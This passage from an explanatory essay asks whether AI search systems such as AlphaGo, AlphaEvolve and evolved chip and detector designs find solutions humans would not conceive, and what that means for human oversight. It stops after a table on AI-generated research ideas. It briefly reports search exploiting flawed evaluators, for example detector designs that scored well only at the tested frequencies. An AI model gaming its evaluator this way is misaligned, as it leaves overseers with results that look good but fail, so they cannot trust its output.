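# Could AI systems find solutions and designs humans would not conceive, and what would that mean for oversight?

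## What does it mean for a solution to be beyond human conception?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce designs, game strategies and mathematical proofs that experts had not thought of and sometimes cannot follow. Human oversight is a person's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and change or stop it. It is unclear how much of that ability remains when the person could not have come up with the system's output. Lawyers encountered this problem when they asked who should be held responsible for harm that nobody foresaw, as did researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, when they asked how anyone could plan for a machine more capable than its makers.

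### Scherer's argument and the C-Path program

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the attorney Scherer (2016) presents a legal version of the argument. Scherer argues that people under time pressure cannot go through all the information they have, so they settle for an answer that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". A computer can go through far more possibilities in the same time, and it does not start with the rules of thumb that lead people to skip some of them. Its answer may therefore be one that people never considered, or one they rejected because another was more intuitive.

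The designers may be as surprised as anyone. But companies build such systems partly because unexpected answers are worth money, so on Scherer's account they intended unforeseen behaviour in general, even if they did not intend the particular act. Liability for negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers developers who argue that the path to an injury was too novel to predict.

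Scherer's most interesting example is C-Path (Computational Pathologist), a program for predicting survival in breast cancer. Pathologists grade a breast tumour by checking under a microscope whether its cancer cells still form tubules, how abnormal their nuclei look, and how many are dividing. This scheme goes back to 1928 and doesn't score the stroma, the supportive tissue around the cancer cells. Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, used the program to measure 6,642 features of both kinds of tissue in images from 248 Dutch patients. They then fitted a statistical model to select the features that best separated women who were alive five years after surgery from women who had died. Eleven features remained predictive when the team repeated the fit on resampled data, and three of them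 described stroma. In 286 patients from a Vancouver hospital, whose survival data had not been used to fit the model, those three features alone predicted survival about as well as the full model.

Daphne Koller, one of the paper's authors, explained the result much as Scherer later would. Pathologists are trained to look at certain structures and not others, and the computer "strips away that bias", she said in Palo Alto Online's *Researchers train computer to evaluate breast cancer* (2011). She told Heidi Ledford, in *Computerized Pathologist Grades Breast Tumors and Predicts Outcomes*, that pathologists "don't look at the stroma at all".

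Scherer somewhat overstates the case when he writes that the finding stood at odds with common sense and prevailing medical thought. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that tied features of the stroma to prognosis, including a scar-like area in the centre of some tumours, and Scherer notes that pathologists suspected the stroma might help. The surprise was how well three measurements of the stroma predicted prognosis without any measurements of the cancer cells. The evidence for ranking stroma above cancer cells is also not overwhelming, since the p-values for the Vancouver patients were 0.004 for stroma and 0.02 for cancer cells.

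The program was also less robust than the headline result suggests. The researchers first had to train it to tell stroma from cancer tissue, using parts of 158 images from both hospitals that they had labelled by hand. When they used only the Dutch labels, the prediction for the Vancouver patients lost statistical significance. Still, later work also links stroma to prognosis. *New breast cancer prognostic factors identified by computer-aided image analysis* (2015) found a stromal feature among four independent predictors, and *Reactive Stroma as a Transversal Prognostic Biomarker for Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (2026) links active stroma to the spread of the disease, though it concludes that the finding still needs a prospective trial.

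### Search, evaluators and learning

C-Path is a simple case of search. A search program generates candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. The search space is the set of all candidates the system could produce. The evaluator is whatever scores them, such as a test, a simulator, a learned model or a person. For C-Path, the candidates were ways of weighting 6,642 measurements, and the evaluator was the record of which patients had survived five years.

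Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, so nobody has to show it a good action first. The system acts, an evaluator returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes actions that earned a high reward more likely.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of mostly human writing, so it initially imitates human writing. They then commonly train it further by reinforcement learning, on tasks such as coding and mathematics where a program can score the answer. At that stage, an answer that no person has written can receive as much reward as a familiar one.

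In each of these methods, people choose the evaluator and the machine supplies the candidates, so a system's makers can know the scoring rule completely and still have little idea which candidates will score well.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The alignment version of the argument comes from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the online reference site Arbital. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do.

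Whether a system is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces. Scherer makes the same point about the systems of 2016, noting that a chess program may play a strange move but is still only playing chess. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot surprise someone who knows the basic strategies, because people can play that game perfectly too. Yudkowsky also allows for a program that is less capable than a person overall but still unpredictable, because it searches a region of the space that people handle badly, and C-Path is an example of this.

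If a machine plays a game better than a person does, that person cannot predict all its moves. This is Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a short proof using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A spectator who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could play those moves, and so play at least as well as Deep Blue. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. That includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played better than they did. They could still predict the result, and the stronger they thought the program was, the surer they could be that it would win, even though they would be less sure of its next move.

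A spectator can be confident that a chess program will win without knowing which moves it will make. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this precise with a thought experiment. A spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue could make. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no insight into which is best, each gets 5%. A second, imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The spectator's predictions for any single turn are the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

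A surprising move also has different implications depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue plays an unlikely-looking move, it has estimated that this move gives it a better chance of winning than any other legal move, so the move is probably better than the spectator had realised. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has just picked a poor move at random, and the spectator should expect to win sooner.

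An overseer looking at a strange AI output is like a spectator who sees a surprising chess move and may not know which player made it. The overseer cannot identify the source from the output alone. It makes sense to trust a surprising move from Deep Blue because people know what the program selects for and how well it selects. Without that knowledge, the strangeness of an output is no evidence that it is good.

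### Unanticipated, unintelligible, uncheckable

"Beyond human conception" can mean several things, and the case for worry changes a good deal depending on which one is in play.

An unanticipated solution is one that people had not thought of before the machine produced it. For example, a navigation app might send a woman who has commuted for twenty years down a street behind the station that she had never considered. When she looks at the map and sees that the street avoids two sets of traffic lights, she easily understands why the route works, and she takes it from then on.

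An unintelligible solution is one that experts cannot follow even after they have been shown it. Yudkowsky's example is the air conditioner as it would look to people of the 11th century. They would understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces. A sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. He calls an agent that wins by such means strongly uncontainable: people would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they caught sight of it in advance. (A few years of physics lessons might change that, so whether a solution is unintelligible depends on who is looking and how long they have.)

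But if the same people were given a working unit, they could stand in the room and feel it get cooler. They could check that the machine works without understanding how. This check is narrow, because they would learn only that the unit cools the room, not what the gas inside does if it leaks.

A solution is uncheckable if people cannot establish whether it is correct or safe by any means they have, including tools. Suppose an adviser tells two parents which of two local schools will make their daughter happier at forty. Both schools were already on their list, and they easily follow the adviser's reasoning. But they cannot establish whether the adviser is right, even by waiting, because they will only see how her life turns out after one of the choices. So a solution can be uncheckable without being unintelligible or unanticipated.

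C-Path's three stromal features show that a single program can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. The most heavily weighted feature makes sense on inspection, because tumours in which the stroma forms large blocks of its own look more like a normal breast, and those patients did better. Another picks up inflammatory cells, which researchers had already linked to a poor outcome. The last measures how much spindle-shaped nuclei in the stroma border on round ones, and Beck and colleagues write that its biological basis was unknown. The team could still test a model containing all three features against the survival of patients in another country.

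### The argument that oversight will fail

In everyday use, human oversight has three parts: seeing, judging and acting. An article in The Pathologist describes clinical note-taking software whose notes a physician reviews, edits and approves before they enter the medical record. The physician can easily see what the software wrote because the note is short, can judge it because they know the patient and the consultation, and can act by changing the text or refusing to sign.

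Each part can fail separately. Scherer is mostly concerned with acting, and he distinguishes a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where nobody can. Solutions beyond human conception mainly make judging harder. When a pathologist who did not know the patients' outcomes used the standard criteria to grade the same small Dutch tissue samples that C-Path had scored, the grades had no significant association with survival, while C-Path's scores had a strong one. The comparison was unfair to the pathologist, because the samples were cores 0.6 mm across, far less tissue than a pathologist normally sees. But a pathologist who overruled C-Path on those samples, going by the standard grade, would have replaced a useful prediction with a much weaker one.

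The general argument then runs as follows.

1. AI systems will find unanticipated solutions.
2. Some of those solutions will be unintelligible.
3. Overseers judge a solution by understanding it.
4. So oversight will fail for the unintelligible ones.

Few people deny that machines will find things nobody had thought of, but some object to crediting the machine. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, stresses that people exert control at every step, from choosing data to testing and tuning. Scherer himself calls the apparent creativity "something of an illusion" that comes from computing power and freedom from human bias. C-Path partly supports both points, since people designed its measurements and chose survival as the target. But the argument only requires that the output be unexpected, and these objections don't make it less so.

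A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects to the claim that some solutions will be unintelligible. The reader argues that a person with pen and paper could carry out every step of Deep Blue's computation, so people can do whatever the machine can do, only more slowly. The reader concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Even someone who finished the arithmetic would have the right move but quite possibly no idea why it was good.

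The premise that overseers judge a solution by understanding it is the most doubtful of the three. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, points out that Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would play. They judged how it searched through possible continuations of the game, rather than its individual moves, and came to a justified belief that it was "trying to win" and doing so effectively. Testing against outcomes, as with the Vancouver patients, can also support a prediction that nobody can explain.

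Arbital rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Brown (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold* that it will soon be impossible to correct machine decisions, but still wants the law to require active human oversight. That position is coherent only if people can constrain a system whose individual decisions they cannot correct.

If overseers may rely on tests, or on knowledge of how a system searches, then the argument shows only that oversight fails for solutions they cannot check, not for every solution they cannot understand. How many uncheckable solutions there will be depends largely on whether checking a solution is easier than finding it.

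## What have machines found that experts had not, and how?

Most machine results that have surprised experts came from the same kind of search as C-Path's, but with very different evaluators. In a board game, the evaluator is ultimately the game's result. For an antenna or a laser instrument, it is usually a physics simulator, and for a mathematical object, it can be a few lines of code. The disproof of a famous geometry conjecture in May 2026 fits this pattern less well, because it came from a language model that had no such program to score its attempts.

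### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to make this move, called a "shoulder hit", only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, recalling that some players suspected the operator had misplaced the stone.

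AlphaGo's choice of move came out of four steps, three of them before the match.

1. DeepMind trained a neural network on positions from games between strong human players, to predict the next move. For any position, this network (the policy) gives each legal move a probability.
2. Versions of the network then played each other, and reinforcement learning made the winning side's moves more likely.
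3. From those self-play games, the team trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position.
4. During a match, AlphaGo searched a tree of possible continuations. The policy from step 1 suggested which branches to look at first. The second network, together with quick simulated games, scored the positions at the ends of the branches.

DeepMind used AlphaGo's policy, the part that had learned from people, to estimate that a human would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times. The policy therefore gave the search very little reason to consider the move. But the more often the search examines a move, the less the policy's estimate counts and the more the scores of the positions that follow count. The positions after move 37 scored well enough to outweigh the policy's low estimate.

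At DeepMind's London office, Marc Lanctot and his colleagues spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan could be. Silver says that Go players now regard the move as reasonable.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver says that over 40 days of training it found the corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Since it had already played the human sequences, unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain the change.

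Poker helps explain why experts miss good moves. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by "overbetting", such as betting around $10,000 into a pot of one or two hundred dollars. Its developer Noam Brown says that strong players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players who go all in for no reason. Avoiding overbets was usually right, but the habit stopped them from looking for the hands where an overbet pays.

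Diplodocus, a 2022 program from Meta for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk, played Germany as a naval power and left its western border weak. The expert Markus Zijlstra, who helped to develop a related program, suspects that he would do better on average if he copied this opening. He doesn't, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have played well. Zijlstra understands the strategy, but he wants consistent results, and the program's evaluator rewarded only the average. Anyone reviewing a strange machine choice should therefore ask whether the machine has found something people missed or just does not account for a risk they care about.

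### How big is a search space?

Suppose an engineer divides a small patch of a chip into a 25 by 25 grid, and each of the 625 cells either has metal or doesn't. There are 2^625 possible layouts, or about 10^188. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

If engineers had accumulated a billion templates and knew a billion variations of each, they would know 10^18 layouts, or one in every 10^170 possible ones. Treating rotations and mirror images as the same layout would reduce the number of possible layouts by a factor of eight at most, which makes no real difference.

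The calculation shows that people have looked at almost none of the possible layouts, so their failure to find a better design is weak evidence that none exists. It doesn't show that any of the untried layouts are good. Nearly all of them are presumably scattered bits of metal that do nothing useful, and engineers chose their templates because those work.

A computer can't check much of it either. Even one that had checked a billion layouts per second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^26. Search works anyway because similar layouts usually behave similarly. Each layout has only 625 neighbours that differ from it in one cell, so a program can try some of them, move to a better one, and repeat. The program may get stuck at a layout that no single change improves, although a much better one exists elsewhere. Programmers deal with this by using many starting points or adding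 some randomness.

### Antennas and radio chips

NASA used this kind of search in the early 2000s for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. Engineers at its Ames Research Center wrote an evolutionary algorithm that kept a population of bent-wire antennas, simulated the radio performance of each one, and produced new antennas by altering and combining the best. The winning antenna looked like a mangled paperclip. In tests it was more efficient than the antenna a contractor had designed by hand, and it flew on the mission. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the antenna requirements changed too, and the engineers could run the search again instead of starting a new design.

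More recent work applies the idea to the chips that send and receive radio signals in phones and car radars. Engineers normally pick familiar components, such as spiral inductors, and spend months adjusting them. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) let a program lay out the metal instead. According to *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), the program divides up to seven stacked layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It flips a pixel at random, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if the circuit improved. It uses no neural network and no training data. One component alone has 10^324 possible layouts, equivalent to about 1,076 yes-or-no pixels.

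The results look like QR codes. The program only produces layouts that existing factories can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured some of them. One is a power amplifier, smaller than a grain of rice, with an efficiency of over 30% at the very high frequencies that car radar uses. In another chip, an amplifier for incoming signals, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, yet the whole reaches a performance that conventional designs had not. (Gruet writes for USC's engineering school, so these comparisons are not independent ones.)

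Chenna told Gruet that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, said the same. A standard simulation predicts what each layout will do, so the chips do not run on unknown physics. But the two engineers cannot yet explain why one arrangement of pixels works better than another in a way that would let them draw the next one by hand. The designs are still easy to check, because anyone with the right equipment can measure how much power an amplifier uses.

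In earlier work, published in Nature Communications in 2024, a team from Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used a different evaluator, a neural network trained to predict how a piece of metal would behave electrically from its shape. The network is much faster than a simulation, so a search can try far more shapes in the same time. ZME Science reports that the method produced filters within minutes, a task that used to take days or weeks. It also quotes the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, on the designs: "Humans cannot understand them, but they can work better."

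The Princeton approach needs a large set of simulated examples before it can start. Gruet writes that it was limited to a single layer of metal, and Chenna estimates that generating enough examples for his multilayer designs would take several decades. A learned evaluator is also least reliable for shapes unlike those it trained on, and a search for novel designs will tend to reach those shapes. Sengupta himself says that human designers still have to correct pitfalls.

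Machine-designed circuits are also in mass production. Bill Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, says in Communications of the ACM's *AI Reinvents Chip Design* that reinforcement learning sometimes produces "bizarre ideas that work". Nvidia's Hopper processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed this way. Each instance is one placement of a circuit on the chip, so there are probably far fewer distinct designs.

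### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time caused by events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatory detects them by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two 4 km arms, and comparing the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari looked for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors.

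The researchers estimate that ten optical elements already allow more than 100 million arrangements, not counting the choices of how reflective each mirror is and how far apart the parts sit. These arrangements are awkward to search in small steps, because a mirror is either present or absent. To solve this, the researchers used a template, a grid of cells in which mirrors surround each beamsplitter. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so the program can remove one by gradually increasing its transparency. It can then choose which parts to use by adjusting numbers, 187 of them for a three-by-three grid.

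A standard simulator evaluated each design by computing its sensitivity at 100 frequencies, with penalties for designs that would put too much laser power through the optics. With fewer frequencies, the search found useless designs that were sensitive only at the exact frequencies tested. A program called Urania improved 1,000 designs in parallel, choosing the better ones more often as starting points and adding a little noise to get them unstuck. It also deleted parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on a single core.

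Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, the planned next generation of LIGO. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so that a new design could beat it only by having a better arrangement, not just better settings. According to the paper, 50 designs beat this tuned version, although the paper's breakdown by target adds up to 59. The largest gains in sensitivity ranged from a factor of 2.2 to 5.3, depending on the target.

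A modest gain in sensitivity can matter a great deal, because a detector that is twice as sensitive reaches twice as far and so covers eight times the volume. For the aftermath of neutron star collisions, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. The researchers calculate that this would let it record up to 68.7 times as many events.

The researchers could partly explain the winning designs afterwards. Most of the designs they examined feed each arm with its own laser from the side, instead of splitting one beam between the arms. In the design for supernovae, they recognised a new form of the "optical spring", a known effect in which the pressure of light on a mirror acts like a spring. The third design they studied closely was the least intuitive, and they gave up half its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to present.

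Nobody has built these detectors or Voyager, so the comparison is between designs on paper. The original search left out the heat-driven jitter of the mirror coatings. When the researchers added it, some of the simplified designs were far too noisy, and the researchers had to optimise those designs again with longer distances between the mirrors. They leave open whether operators could keep such an instrument stable.

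### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop it uses.

1. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs so far and shows them to a large language model, which writes altered versions.
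3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The higher-scoring ones become the basis for the next round.

Suppose the user wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no three points all linked to each other and no closed loop of four points. An ordinary search would add and remove links, but AlphaEvolve alters programs that build networks. This helps because the best mathematical objects can often be described by a short program, while the mediocre ones on which an ordinary search gets stuck often can't.

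In practice, Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. A call to a language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but a single call can produce a program that searches millions of candidates and takes little. The resulting chain of search programs may be hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the object it finds.

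AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1). The system found it by making 15 successive changes to a program that searched for such methods.

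Saving one multiplication in 49 adds up because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it applies at five levels and needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)^5 is about 0.90.

People improved the result quickly. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used the symmetries of the problem to turn it into an equivalent method without complex numbers. They later found a version with smaller rounding errors, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026). They also mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, though that one could not be written without complex numbers. This casts some doubt on the suggestion in AlphaEvolve's announcement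 that nobody had thought of the method.

AlphaEvolve's record is good but mixed. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had matched the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 open problems and improved on it in 20%. When Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, it matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several, and fell short on others. They add that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. AlphaEvolve's main advantage is that it can work through many problems with little supervision.

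Their experiments also suggest that the language model doesn't need to be especially capable. On one fairly simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that included weaker ones, possibly because the weaker models produced more varied ideas. On a harder problem, though, the small model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

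People using AlphaEvolve still have to specify what they want. For the mathematical problems, this usually took a few hours at most. In the projects described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to write down and working out how to score candidates so that the search led to valid solutions. If the evaluator has a flaw, the search can produce programs that exploit it.

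### The disproof of an Erdős conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart along a line gives n − 1 such pairs, and placing them in a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A grid can do much better with a different distance. In a large grid of n points with spacing 1, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, which gives about 8n pairs. Some larger numbers are the sum of two squares in many more ways. With the best choice for each n, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant.

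The extra term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly, so this grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that nobody could do essentially better. Noga Alon, a leading researcher in the field, believes every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model did not give a value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that it can be 0.014. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof, in which δ is about 6 × 10^−38. Even that is enough to disprove the conjecture, which rules out any fixed positive δ.

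The idea builds on Erdős's grid, whose points mathematicians can treat as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers have their own primes, and products of many primes produce the useful distances. There are many larger number systems of the same general kind. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's construction is to pick one of them and use more and more of its primes, but Sawin explains that this gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks. Anyone who tried it would have had good reason to think that changing the number system doesn't help.

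The model instead kept the set of ordinary primes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to construct suitable sequences, but had not used them on this problem.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because finding it required one mathematician to do several unlikely things. They had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, expect other number systems to be worth the trouble, and know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to see that the resulting question was already solvable. The other contributors' experience supports this. W. T. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him that the conjecture might be false. Jacob Tsimerman did look for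 a counterexample, using number systems of limited complexity. He considered letting the complexity grow but found this "very scary", because such calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail.

Nobody had a reason to bring together the experts who wrote the commentary and ask them to look for a counterexample, but Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had, they could have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's.

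OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. The company gave it a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced this proof in a single attempt. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It ran quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, which it then worked out methodically. This also looks like search, but the model judged its own candidates as it went.

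That judgment was good in this case, but one success is little evidence of how often it is good. Wood points out that the result leaves out the times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from running systems on whole lists of problems, some of which they solved.

### When does this kind of search work?

Krenn and colleagues suggest that their approach can succeed wherever there is an enormous space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear definition of what counts as better. AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve fit this description well if we replace "simulator" with "evaluator". Evaluation can still require a lot of computation in total. The detector search used more than a million processor-hours, though building thousands of detectors to see which works would have taken far more resources.

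The games and the Erdős problem show a further condition, which is that the final choice must not depend on human habits. The machine can still start with human knowledge. AlphaGo learned from human games, the USC program can start from a spiral, and AlphaEvolve depends on language models trained on human writing. In each case human knowledge influenced where the search began or which candidates it tried first, but a candidate that people would have dismissed could still be chosen if it scored well. Given limited time, strong human players had a sensible reason to skip overbets, and Tsimerman had one to avoid number systems of growing complexity.

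The model that produced the Erdős disproof had no easy-to-run evaluator, at least while it was working on the problem. If it went through the usual reinforcement learning, its training may have used an evaluator that shaped how it reasons. But people had to check the proof itself. Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang, another contributor, thinks it helped that the simplified argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

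## Are such solutions out of human reach, or only unfamiliar?

People developed the number theory behind the Erdős disproof, wrote the simulator that scored the detector designs, and invented the rules of Go. A sceptic can therefore accept that the results are surprising and still say that machines only search spaces people have defined. The more practical question for an overseer is whether people could have reached the solution themselves, or can at least learn it after seeing it.

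### The case that machines explore but do not originate

The computer engineer Georgios Mappouras makes the sceptical argument in *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs*, published in Mind Matters. Mind Matters isn't a neutral venue, since it belongs to a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism". Mappouras distinguishes "output novelty", where an existing algorithm produces a result nobody had seen, from "algorithmic novelty", the invention of a new method. On his account, a chess engine that surprises grandmasters shows only output novelty, because people invented its method of combining tree search with a way of pruning bad branches. He thinks the same holds for language models, because people chose their architecture, training process and objective, and so defined the space the models search.

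The distinction is hard to apply when the output is a method. Mappouras counts the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, as algorithmic novelty. AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications is also a method that other programs can use. Mappouras could reply that AlphaEvolve didn't design its own search, but people accept Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices as new even though he didn't design his own brain.

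Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* summarises a finer set of categories from the philosopher Margaret Boden. She considers a result creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes three ways of producing one. Combinational creativity joins existing ideas. Exploratory creativity extends a framework that people already use. Transformational creativity changes the framework itself, as the invention of negative numbers did by giving 2 − 3 a meaning.

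Libratus's overbets look exploratory, because the rules of poker had always allowed them. The Erdős disproof looks mostly combinational, because it applied known number theory to a problem in geometry. But these labels are open to dispute. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Mark Sellke says the model's construction is "totally different" from the square grid, but one can also present it as a generalisation of Erdős's grid.

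Duede also reports wide agreement that mechanically checking every possibility is not a creative approach, however good the answer. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs of 101, or 5,050. A computer that adds the numbers one at a time gets the same total without using the pattern. The searches for antennas and detectors did not check every possibility, because there were far too many. However an answer was found, an overseer mostly needs to know whether it is right.

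The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the sceptic. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error in that estimate to the zeros of a certain function, the inputs for which it equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they are all on its middle line, at 1/2, which would keep the error as small as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis, in code that software can check step by step.

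Ana Caraiani, a mathematics professor at Imperial College London, considers the claimed proof largely an achievement of human thought, because the AI relied on mathematical structures that people had built (Financial Times, reported in Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*). Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports her on this. He calls the argument "a descendant of Stepanov's", an older one that settled a related problem. But he also credits Claude with key steps. He says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

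Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In Boden's terms, it would have to be transformational or combinational. James Maynard of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much uses existing techniques.

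Human mathematicians also rely on structures that other people built. Duede's example is Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing a link between elliptic curves and modular forms that others had already conjectured. Wiles is still credited with originating his proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, that a human who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. Caraiani's remark is a reasonable claim about who deserves credit, but it does not settle whether people would have found the proof without the machine, or how many can follow it now.

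### Ideas that lost ground once researchers tried them

There is some evidence that the novelty is real. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked experts to rate research ideas about language technology without telling them whether a person or a language model had written each one. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The model's ideas came from a kind of search. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

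Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas were any good. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics that researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for those 43 ideas.

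| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

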